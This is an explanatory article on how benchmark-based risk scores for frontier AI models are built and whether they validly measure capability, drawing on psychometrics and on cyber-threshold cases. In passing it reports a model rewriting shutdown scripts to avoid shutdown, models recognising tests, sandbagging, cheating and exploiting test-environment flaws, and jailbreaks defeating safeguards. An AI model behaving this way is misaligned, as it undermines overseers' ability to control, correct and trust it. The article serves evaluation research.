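# Units and construct validity of benchmark-based risk scores for frontier AI systems

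## What a benchmark-based risk score is

A benchmark-based risk score is a number or grade derived from an AI model's test results and offered as a measure of how dangerous the model is. Companies, government bodies and independent testing groups publish such scores mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The scores cover a few feared harms, chiefly cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, manipulation of people, and AI systems that escape human control. They are reported like ordinary measurements, as a percentage such as 72% or a named level such as "High", but inferring danger from test results takes several steps of reasoning, any of which can fail.

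### From one question to a percentage

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring a model's answers. A harmless item might read: "A recipe for 12 muffins needs 300 grams of flour. How many grams do 20 muffins need?" The tester sends this text (the prompt) to the model, usually with an instruction about format, such as ending with only the number. The model may work inside a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools or memory, or divides up the work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a calculator. The model returns some working and the number 500.

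A scorer then turns the response into a mark. For the muffin question, the scorer could be a short program that compares the last number in the response with 500 and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It would give 0 to "half a kilo", even though that answer is correct. Longer answers need a human grader or a second AI model with a rubric. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses an AI judge to mark laboratory protocols from 1 to 10, where a mark below 5 means that an essential component is missing. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute then tested selected protocols in a real laboratory to check that the rubric's marks were meaningful.

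Models answer with some randomness, so testers give them each item more than once. AISI usually runs ten attempts per task. With N items, K attempts at each, and a mark of 0 or 1 per attempt, the benchmark score is the sum of the marks divided by N × K.

That average loses information. Suppose model A solves 72 items out of 100 every time and never solves the other 28, while model B solves each of the 100 items in 72% of attempts. Both score 72%. A user who can try everything twice and recognise a right answer gets 72% from model A and about 92% from model B. This difference matters little for a school exam, but it may be the main consideration when assessing what a persistent attacker could achieve.

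A suite is several benchmarks run and reported together, often with their scores averaged again into an overall score. The toolkit paper *DeepSight* (2026) gives 14 models a percentage score on each of nine kinds of frontier risk and ranks the models by overall score. The ranking alone does not show that the overall scores span only about 13 percentage points, or how much a model's results vary by risk. No model comes first on more than two of the nine, and DeepSeek-R1 comes first on the test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests) but last on WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge relevant to weapons.

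### Capability, propensity, safeguards and risk

Capability is what a model can do under given conditions. Propensity is what it tends to do when it has several options. Safeguards are measures that prevent the model or its users from doing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be.

The same model can look alarming or reassuring depending on whether a test measures its capability, its safeguards or its propensities. In late 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the model compromised the network in every completed run. The testers had switched off its cyber safeguards, so the result measures capability, and AISI warns that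 it does not reflect performance in public deployment. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the testing company Gray Swan, reports a 1.4% chance that a single attempt breaks the same model's safeguards against requests for help with chemical weapons. It also reports a measure of propensity: the model cheated in 0.8% of runs on ordinary tasks. These results measure different properties, so they do not conflict and cannot be sensibly averaged.

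Safeguards can also distort a measurement of capability, because a model that refuses a dangerous question gets the same zero as a model that does not know the answer. Some researchers therefore test "helpful-only" versions, which have not been trained to refuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this among the remedies for a wider problem, which is that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

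The distinction between capability and risk matters in practice for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's external filters. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned but could not revise or veto, found the model's dangerous capabilities below those of the best proprietary and open-weight models in all five domains tested. But the model's safety performance fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 under jailbreak attacks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards. Concordia AI concluded that lower capability does not necessarily mean lower risk in deployment.

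Propensity scores can mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested, because it may then behave better or worse than usual. Without guardrails, the DeepSeek model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases to avoid being shut down; with guardrails, it did so in 12%. Concordia AI also saw frequent signs that the model recognised this kind of test, and it advises care in interpreting the result.

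### The forms in which scores appear

Six forms cover most of what developers and testers publish:

- A pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*; OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.
- A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model turns down. In Concordia AI's monitoring for the third quarter of 2025, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful requests in a biology benchmark named SOSBench-Bio, as *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* relates.
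- A composite index merges several results into one figure. The Risk Index on the same monitoring platform draws on capability and safety scores, and its highest value for loss of control rose 50% in a year.
- A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. On cyber tasks, AISI found, this length was under ten minutes at the start of 2023 and had passed an hour by the middle of 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.
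- A threshold level is a grade that triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI's safety framework has two, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs robust safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical needs them even during development, according to the excerpts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of developers' policies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.
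- Expected damage is probability multiplied by loss, so that a 1% yearly chance of losing $500 million comes to $5 million a year. The methods are still unsettled: Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, compare two leading approaches and draw on a workshop of 22 experts for a list of open questions.

The unit of a risk score matters as much as the number. Gray Swan runs red-teaming competitions in which members of the public try to break models' safeguards. According to its published figures, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, and 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) managed at least one break. Both percentages are correct, so someone can make the safeguards look stronger or weaker by choosing which one to quote.

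### Four inferences from a response to a decision

A developer that holds back a model because of a test result has reasoned from the model's responses to a score, from the score to a capability, from the capability to harm in the world, and from the harm to a decision.

Turning responses into a score requires that the scorer mark correctly, that the model actually attempt the task, and that there be enough attempts to average out luck. Twelve successes in twelve runs are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as about 78%. A model can also reach a correct answer in a way the test didn't intend. When Concordia AI audited the logs of its DeepSeek tests for refusals on capability tasks and for unintended solution paths, it saw some tendency to search for answers directly or to exploit flaws in the test environment.

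Reading the score as a measure of capability requires a larger assumption: that the items represent the ability in question and that the model performed as well as it could. Psychologists call the first part construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the abstract property it is meant to capture. Bengio and colleagues note that models can score too high by using shortcuts on multiple-choice questions or by having trained on data that contains the test questions. Sandbagging and poor scaffolds lower scores. AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised average success on a software-engineering benchmark by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold. What a score supports also depends on how many different tasks the test samples. Zero Energy is one network, so twelve runs on it are better evidence of the model's reliability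 there than of its chances against networks in general.

A high score on a realistic task is therefore better evidence than a low one. If the model did not cheat, a high score shows that it can do the task at least under those conditions, whereas a low score may only mean that the testers did not find the right prompt, tools or budget. This is a problem because claims that a model is safe enough to release without extra safeguards usually rest on low scores.

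Harm depends on more conditions than capability does. Somebody must have access to the model and want to do damage (or the model itself must be inclined to), the safeguards and the victims' defences must fail, and no other obstacle may prevent the harm. Many real networks have active defenders, which Zero Energy lacked. Some tests try to cover part of the gap between capability and harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two kinds. "Bottleneck" assessments check whether a model supplies the particular skill that experts think holds attackers back. In "threat simulations", novices attempt a long stretch of a mock attack with and without the model. These simulations measure uplift, the improvement in what people can do when they have the model. AISI reports one such comparison, in which non-experts who used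 frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task as a group with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This comparison is much closer to real-world conditions than a quiz score, but many steps remain between a written protocol and an injury.

Bengio and colleagues describe systematic data on the prevalence and severity of AI-related harms as limited for most risks, so nobody can yet calibrate risk scores against outcomes as insurers calibrate premiums against claims. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, finds that testers often treat proxies such as refusal rates as if they were real-world outcomes. It gives the example that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

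Even with a perfect estimate of harm, someone has to choose how much risk is acceptable, and compared with what. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes the level of ability at which a model could enable extreme harm without further safeguards from the level of safety at which a developer may deploy it with safeguards in place. Developers also choose between a fixed historical baseline and a marginal one, which counts only the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Given the same estimate, a developer could block a release under the fixed baseline but permit it under the marginal one. Bengio and colleagues know of no established mechanism for validating these choices before release.

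A developer can avoid most of this reasoning if a new model scores consistently lower on relevant benchmarks than a model it has already judged safe enough to release. The developer may then infer that the new model is safe enough too. Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment. It requires only a reliable ordering of the two models, not an estimate of harm, and it seems reasonable for models well behind the frontier. But any mistake in the earlier judgement carries over to the new one, and the method works only if the safeguards are comparable and the tests cover the skills that matter. It also cannot be used for the most capable model yet built.

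### Who relies on the scores

Developers are the most direct users of benchmark-based risk scores. As of December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, which describe how they will test for severe risks and respond to them. METR counts nine with capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Most of the frameworks compare test results with these thresholds, but their methods differ. xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, while Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds for flexibility. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) includes results on hard benchmarks, and an index that aggregates many of them, among the evidence for reports on unreleased models that companies use in-house.

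Outsiders can't easily tell how much a score constrains a company's decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' safety frameworks against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The grades ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and the commitments were often too vague for a reader to predict what a company would decide.

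The government institute AISI has tested more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023, and its stated purpose is to inform governments about the risks. Independent monitors also publish their own numbers. Gray Swan has reports on 78 model releases, Concordia AI's platform follows 15 developers, and the nonprofit FAR.AI opened a public ranking of safeguards in July 2026. The headline of its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), was a hundredfold gap between models. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

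Regulators have begun to write such measurements into rules. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their own thresholds for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

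## Whether a test measures the capability it is named for

The EU code and the California law both refer to a model's capabilities, which testers can only infer from its responses. Psychologists face the same problem when they measure intelligence or anxiety, and they have argued for seventy years about when such an inference is sound.

### Three accounts of validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the classic account, addresses how to check a test when no accepted standard exists to compare it with. An employer who gives applicants a test with blocks can later compare their scores with their job performance, but a psychologist who wants to measure proneness to anxiety has no such standard.

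Cronbach and Meehl treated the proposed meaning of a test score as a scientific hypothesis. The hypothesis belongs to what they called a nomological network, a system of laws that connect the construct with other constructs and with things people can observe. In their example, test scores correlate 0.50 with how much a student's palms sweat on hearing that he has failed an exam. The test could therefore measure anxiety, but it could also measure academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores also correlate with an established anxiety scale (0.68) and with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45), and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. These results support the anxiety interpretation and make ambition an unlikely explanation.

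Forty years later, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of how people interpret test scores and act on that interpretation, not of the test itself. A chemistry quiz, for example, might be good evidence of what a model knows but poor evidence of whether it could guide a novice through laboratory work.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, proposed a simpler and stricter definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They want researchers to study how the attribute produces the scores, rather than how it correlates with other attributes.

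Messick and Borsboom would probably disagree about whether the loss-of-control grades in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) are valid. The paper's public dashboard combines benchmark results into scores for AI developers on four kinds of risk, where a higher score means safer behaviour. For loss of control, which covers deception, power-seeking and plain misalignment, Anthropic scores 75.4 out of 100 (a B+) and Mistral 25.2 (a D-). If these tendencies have separate causes, so that a model can be deceptive without seeking power, then no single attribute inside the models produces the grade, and by Borsboom's definition it is not a valid measure of one. Messick could still accept a modest interpretation, such as "this developer's models misbehave less often in tests of this kind", if the evidence supported it.

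Such a composite can be useful even if it fails Borsboom's test. The Apgar score, a respected medical score for newborn babies, adds up five signs that need not correlate with one another, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out. But Borsboom's definition is still helpful because it discourages people from describing an average as a trait that could explain a model's behaviour.

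The two views also differ on whether readers' understanding of a score affects its validity. In a survey of 21 people who had tried the dashboard, 20 reported understanding what the score represents, but only 10 reported understanding what it does not represent. Messick's view treats this gap as a validity problem because unsupported interpretations make a score invalid, while on Borsboom's view it has no bearing on whether the test measures anything.

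### Evidence about what a score means

On either view, testers need evidence. Content evidence concerns whether the items sample the whole construct. Cronbach and Meehl describe the ideal procedure as defining the full universe of possible items and drawing from it systematically. According to Messick, a test can fall short by leaving out important parts of the construct or by producing scores that depend on something irrelevant to it. Irrelevant difficulty lowers scores, as when the muffin scorer rejects "half a kilo", and irrelevant easiness raises them, as when a model has seen the questions in training.

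Scores on a valid test should agree with other measures of the same construct (convergent evidence) and differ from measures of other constructs (discriminant evidence). Desai and colleagues looked for both kinds of evidence in BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark of social bias. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that it cannot be determined from the text. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Across 53 models, the ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks, with an average correlation 0.15 higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

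The result fits what the BBQ items look like, but it doesn't prove that BBQ accuracy measures reasoning. The other bias benchmarks may measure bias poorly, and the analysis doesn't adjust for a general ability that could raise scores on many benchmarks at once. The result still matters in practice because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models.

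Predictive evidence shows that a score forecasts an outcome outside the test. For a risk score, that outcome is harm, or at least success in realistic attempts to cause it. An employer can check a hiring test against how well applicants later do in the job. People who test for catastrophic risks want to prevent the outcomes that would provide equivalent data, so uplift trials are usually the closest substitute.

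Cronbach and Meehl warned against using such findings to declare a test "valid". They recommended estimating how valid it is, and showed that correlations can give rough bounds. The square of the correlation between two measures is the proportion of variance they share. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, then creativity accounts for roughly 0.60² = 36% or more of that variance. The true share therefore lies between roughly 36% and 84%. Developers rarely report even a range this wide for a risk score.

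Reliability differs from validity: a reliable test gives consistent results when someone repeats it or when different scorers mark the same answers. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks, presumably because leaving the bookings unchanged counted as correct. This agent would score 38% on every run, with perfect agreement among the scorers, so the score would be perfectly reliable. It still would not measure the ability to book flights, and more runs would narrow the error bars without fixing that.

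A very unreliable score is mostly noise, so it cannot be a good measure of anything. Reliability is therefore necessary for validity, and it is much easier to demonstrate than validity, which may be why published checks so often stop there. Emmerson and colleagues report that the AI judges behind their dashboard agree with human graders about as well as the humans agree with each other (0.78 to 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). This is good evidence that the judges apply the rubrics as people would, but it doesn't show whether the benchmarks measure systemic risk.

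### From a concept to a pass rate

Much of what a score leaves out is lost before anyone runs a model. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a four-level framework from political science. The background concept is everything people mean by a term. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, including the observable signs to look for. The instrument consists of the tasks, the scorer and the rule for combining marks. The measurement is the resulting number.

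Offensive cyber capability is an example of the first level. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the ability to "identify vulnerabilities, generate exploits, or assist in cyberattacks". That is still too vague to test, since assistance could range from explaining a technical term to running a whole attack. The table follows the concept down to AISI's result for GPT-6.2 Astra on the simulated network Zero Energy. The definition in the second row is an illustration, not AISI's.

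| Level | Offensive cyber capability | What drops out at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything that attackers, defenders and governments mean by the term | Nothing yet |
| Systematized concept | The ability to take over an unfamiliar company network without human help | Deceiving employees, helping human attackers, staying hidden, attacking other kinds of target |
| Instrument | One simulated network, a set of tools, a budget and a rule for what counts as success | Other company networks, active defenders |
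| Measurement | 12 successes in 12 runs, or 100% | The methods the model used, the cost and time of each run, how close it came to failing |

Every measurement leaves something out, so none of these losses is a mistake in itself. They become a problem when a reader takes "100%" in the bottom row to describe the top row.

The framework also separates disputes about the concept from disputes about the instrument, which people easily confuse. One dispute about the concept is whether tricking employees should count as a cyber capability. A bank's head of security may have a better answer to that than a machine-learning engineer, and a better scorer won't settle it. Whether the scorer overlooked a successful attack is a dispute about the instrument. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument, which hides disputes about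 the concept. Two benchmarks of mathematical reasoning illustrate the result. MATH is meant to measure problem-solving, while FrontierMath is meant to gauge AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. A model could be good at one and poor at the other, and both scores would count as "mathematical reasoning".

Caban suggests that losses of valid signal multiply across the stages of a benchmark. A benchmark that keeps 70% of the valid signal in generating its tasks, 80% in simulating users and 75% in scoring would keep at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42% overall. Errors at one stage do carry over to the next, but these percentages are only an example, and Caban presents the formula as a heuristic that assumes the losses are independent. Caban applied it to five widely used benchmark configurations but could not quantify the loss from scoring for any of them.

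Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, work from the other end: they start with the claim that somebody wants to make and ask what evidence it needs. The Zero Energy result could support several claims, and they are not equally hard to defend:

- "The model compromised Zero Energy in all 12 runs" needs only accurate logs and a sound scorer.
- "The model can usually take over networks of this kind" needs results from a representative sample of such networks.
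- "The model has a high offensive cyber capability" also needs agreement with different sorts of cyber test, and some check that the scores don't merely reflect general ability.
- "Releasing the model would increase the damage from cyberattacks" needs evidence about attackers, defenders and safeguards, which no run on a simulated network can supply.

### What two reviews of benchmarks found

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed language model benchmarks from six leading AI conferences to see how often benchmark makers collect such evidence. The review started with 46,114 articles published up to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, GPT-4o mini reduced them to 522, and human reviewers chose 445 for the full review. A team of 29 experts recorded how each article defined what it was testing, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what it claimed.

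Most of the articles (78%) defined the phenomenon they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their items from readily available datasets, which can introduce a bias that is hard to notice. For example, if a mathematics benchmark reuses a no-calculator exam, the questions will have numbers that are easy to work with, and a model's score won't predict its performance on harder ones. Only 53% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

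These percentages are approximate. When a second reviewer assessed 46 of the articles, the two reviewers agreed only moderately (0.52 on average, on a scale corrected for chance). The review covers academic benchmarks of all kinds, about 8% of them on alignment. It does not cover the private tests on which developers base many safety decisions, which could be better or worse.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviews 210 safety benchmarks and sorts them by how well people already understood the risks in question. Of these, 170 (81%) test for predefined risks with predefined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 look for new examples of risks that researchers anticipate, and just two look for wholly unforeseen behaviour. A fixed test can't reasonably be expected to find risks that nobody has imagined, so a suite of fixed tests can't justify a general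 statement that a model is safe.

The reviewers also looked at how the benchmarks handle likelihood and severity. Most (166, or 79%) rely mainly or entirely on the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

To bring refusal rates closer to real exposure, the review proposes multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real use. This can change which category looks riskier. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 84.8% of requests in a benchmark's sexual content category and 80.6% in its violence and extremism category. In the dataset of real conversations that the review used, sexual content made up 5.93% and violence and extremism 0.79%. The formula gives 0.152 × 0.0593 ≈ 0.0090 for sexual content and 0.194 × 0.0079 ≈ 0.0015 for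 violence and extremism, so unrefused requests would be about six times as common for sexual content. (The review prints 0.0012 for sexual content and 0.0115 for violence and extremism, which reverses the order and does not follow from the formula.) The correction still assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark prompts, and it does not account for severity.

### Which capabilities the questions cover

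Prandi and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure content coverage for AI regulation. They used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to match 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with 13 capabilities and nine propensities from the EU's Code of Practice. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's labels agreed well with those of human experts (0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, corrected for chance).

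The model matched 31 questions with offensive cyber capability, 17 with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities, and five with autonomy. It matched none with evading human oversight, self-replication and self-improvement, or automated AI research, all of which matter for loss of control.

The zeros are less surprising given the six benchmarks Prandi and colleagues chose, which test general knowledge, common sense, reasoning, truthfulness and social bias. They left out coding and mathematics benchmarks as having little direct relevance to safety, although coding is relevant to cyberattacks and AI research. They also left out SecureBio, a biological-security test that appears in their own table of benchmarks used by OpenAI and Anthropic. Their analysis shows that popular general-purpose benchmarks do not test for loss of control, which is worth knowing. Caban repeats this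 as a finding about "the entire public benchmark corpus", but six benchmarks can't support a claim that broad.

The coverage analysis has a validity problem of its own, so its high figures deserve as much suspicion as its zeros. Most of the 88% coverage reported for harmful manipulation comes from questions labelled as tests of hallucination or bias. A wrong answer to an ordinary exam question counted as a hallucination, and hallucination counted towards manipulation. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, concern the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

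Since then, Emmerson and colleagues have built their dashboard from 1,188 items in 19 public benchmarks and used it to assess 18 models. Unlike the six benchmarks in the earlier analysis, these include a group chosen specifically for loss of control. But the safety score reflects propensity, and the optional adjustment for capability uses an index of general intelligence, so neither shows whether a model could copy itself or evade its overseers if it tried. Specialised tests exist for some of the missing capabilities, such as METR's tests of skills relevant to AI research. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage is uneven and that experts may disagree about which benchmark belongs to which risk.

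They also reword the published items and place them in simulated workplace scenarios, since models may have memorised the originals. A human rater who compared samples of the new versions with the originals judged that 83% still tested the same harm. Rewording items to avoid memorisation can therefore change what they test, and this happened most often with items on manipulation.

### Whether a benchmark can define its own construct

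A tester could try to avoid all these difficulties by defining "offensive cyber capability" as the pass rate on a particular suite. There is then no question of whether the suite measures it. This position, called operationalism, is attractive because the definition is precise, anyone with access to the suite can apply it, and nobody has to speculate about hidden attributes. Cronbach and Meehl quote the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who dismissed the idea that a test measures anything beyond its specific criterion as "pure speculation".

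Operationalism works well enough for some purposes. A law could require extra safeguards for every model that scores above 50% on a named suite, just as drink-driving laws limit blood alcohol. The rule would be clear even if nobody agreed on what the suite measured. But legislators chose to limit blood alcohol because it predicts crashes, and an equally clear limit on a substance that didn't predict them would be pointless.

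Cronbach and Meehl use the thermometer to argue against operationalism, even though people's trust in thermometers over their own sense of heat seems to support it. Thermometers first had to agree roughly with how hot things felt. Then it turned out that different observers got the same readings, that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and that readings rose almost in line with the pressure of a gas. Finally, physicists developed a theory that explained why mercury expands with heat. Thermometers became authoritative because their readings fit into a network of laws, and no AI benchmark yet has comparable support.

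A benchmark can become an accepted standard without scientific laws to support it. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how this happened with RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for toxic language that relies on an automated classifier, Perspective API. Critics have found that the classifier has biases and other limitations. A strict operationalist couldn't make sense of this criticism, because if toxicity is defined as whatever the classifier reports, the classifier can't be wrong about it.

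Defining a capability as whatever the test measures fails once somebody uses the score to predict harm. Suppose a developer trains a model on tasks much like those in a cyber suite, and its pass rate rises from 40% to 80%. By the operational definition, its capability has doubled. Whether the model would now succeed in more real attacks is an empirical question that no definition can settle. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same problem in schools, observing that if coaching improves test scores but not schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability.

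A more careful operationalist could give up the word "capability" and record only how well the score predicts outcomes. That is reasonable where outcomes are plentiful, but the worst harms from AI offer few outcomes to check against, and the next model may be able to do things that no earlier model could. Cronbach and Meehl noted that people who use tests in practice usually need predictions about situations where nobody has measured the correlation. They then have to reason from what the test-taker can do in general. Anyone who uses a benchmark score to predict an unprecedented attack reasons the same way, and so needs evidence that the benchmark measures the general ability.

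## How safety thresholds are tied to particular tests

Developers make this kind of prediction whenever they decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The threshold describes something dangerous that a model could do in the world, while the evidence comes from a handful of tests. Somebody has to choose those tests and decide what result is high enough to count as crossing the threshold.

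### OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks

Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model has "Critical" cyber capability if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's maker) in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits of every severity for them, without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. "Hardened" roughly means set up to resist attack. Neither condition defines how much hardening is enough, and the first gives no number for "many".

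GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes six automated cyber benchmarks, four public and two internal, but sets no Critical threshold on any of them. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known browser flaws into working exploits, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest effort setting. OpenAI suspects that memorization inflated this score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. ExploitBench also uses known flaws rather than zero-days, so even a score of 100% without memorization would not settle whether the model meets the exploit condition.

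OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws published after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that this version used 20 such flaws, and that Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in the process.

The trials closest to the threshold's wording had no numerical score. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and common research tools, then supervised it without contributing ideas. Astra produced a working exploit for a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to that release. Astra also broke the security of an operating system within 12 hours.

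Two targets are not "many", but the security company Irregular, an outside tester, tested Astra on more. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets".

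Whether Astra reaches the Critical threshold depends on what "hardened" means. The evidence for Critical is good if an up-to-date browser with its normal protections qualifies, but Irregular's results count against a Critical rating if the word is reserved for the best-defended systems. OpenAI's own summary is looser than its framework. It drops the word "critical" and describes Astra as able to exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step", but adds the condition that Astra has "the right tools and access".

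OpenAI also applied two standards of proof within a month. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it tightened security and paused some internal work on that basis. On 1 September, it announced that Astra did meet the threshold. Poor tests push a model up a level under the August standard, because doubt counts against it, but leave it where it is under the September standard.

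### What the British test adds

AISI's result on Zero Energy is relevant mainly to the attack condition, since a simulated company network is not a real critical system. AISI built its recent series of harder test networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the test is meant to show whether a model can find its own way into a company network whose design has gone through a security review. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI sees the results as a sign of rapid progress since April, when a model first completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network.

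Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) mentions three test conditions: disabled safeguards, no active defenders, and a setup error that gave the model extra access. These conditions differ in how well they fit the wording of the threshold.

Testing a model with its safeguards switched off suits the threshold, which concerns what the model can do. If testers left the safeguards on, a model with strong safeguards could score below the level that requires them.

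The wording leaves open whether the target must have defenders. If "hardened" means only securely configured, an unwatched network can qualify. But a bank employs people who may notice an intruder and lock it out, and an end-to-end attack has to get past them. If the attack condition includes such defenders, Zero Energy covers only part of it.

Giving the models extra access by mistake conflicts with the threshold's wording, which allows the model only a broad goal. How much this matters depends on whether the models could have gained that access by themselves. Rerunning the test with the error fixed would help answer that and should not cost much, since Thesis9 puts GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

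Zero Energy and the browser trial together make Critical a reasonable judgement, although neither test strictly meets the wording. AISI published its result three months after OpenAI had assigned the label and released GPT-6 Astra, so for that model the result served only as a later check on the decision.

### Numerical lines in Shanghai

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, sorts models into green, yellow and red zones in its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). A red line marks an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line marks a concrete threat scenario that could lead to one. Developers may deploy models in the green zone routinely. They should strengthen safeguards and control deployment for models in the yellow zone, and suspend development or deployment of those in the red zone. To draw the lines, the laboratory considers where a model would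 be deployed, who or what poses the threat, and which capabilities would make it possible. In July 2025, none of its 18 models crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks.

The laboratory has also proposed numerical cut-offs for two benchmarks of hacking exercises, a safety score of 0.6 on CyBench and 0.5 on PACEbench. A safety score falls as the pass rate rises, so a lower score is worse. If the score is defined most simply, as one minus the share of tasks solved, 0.6 means the model solved 40% of the exercises.

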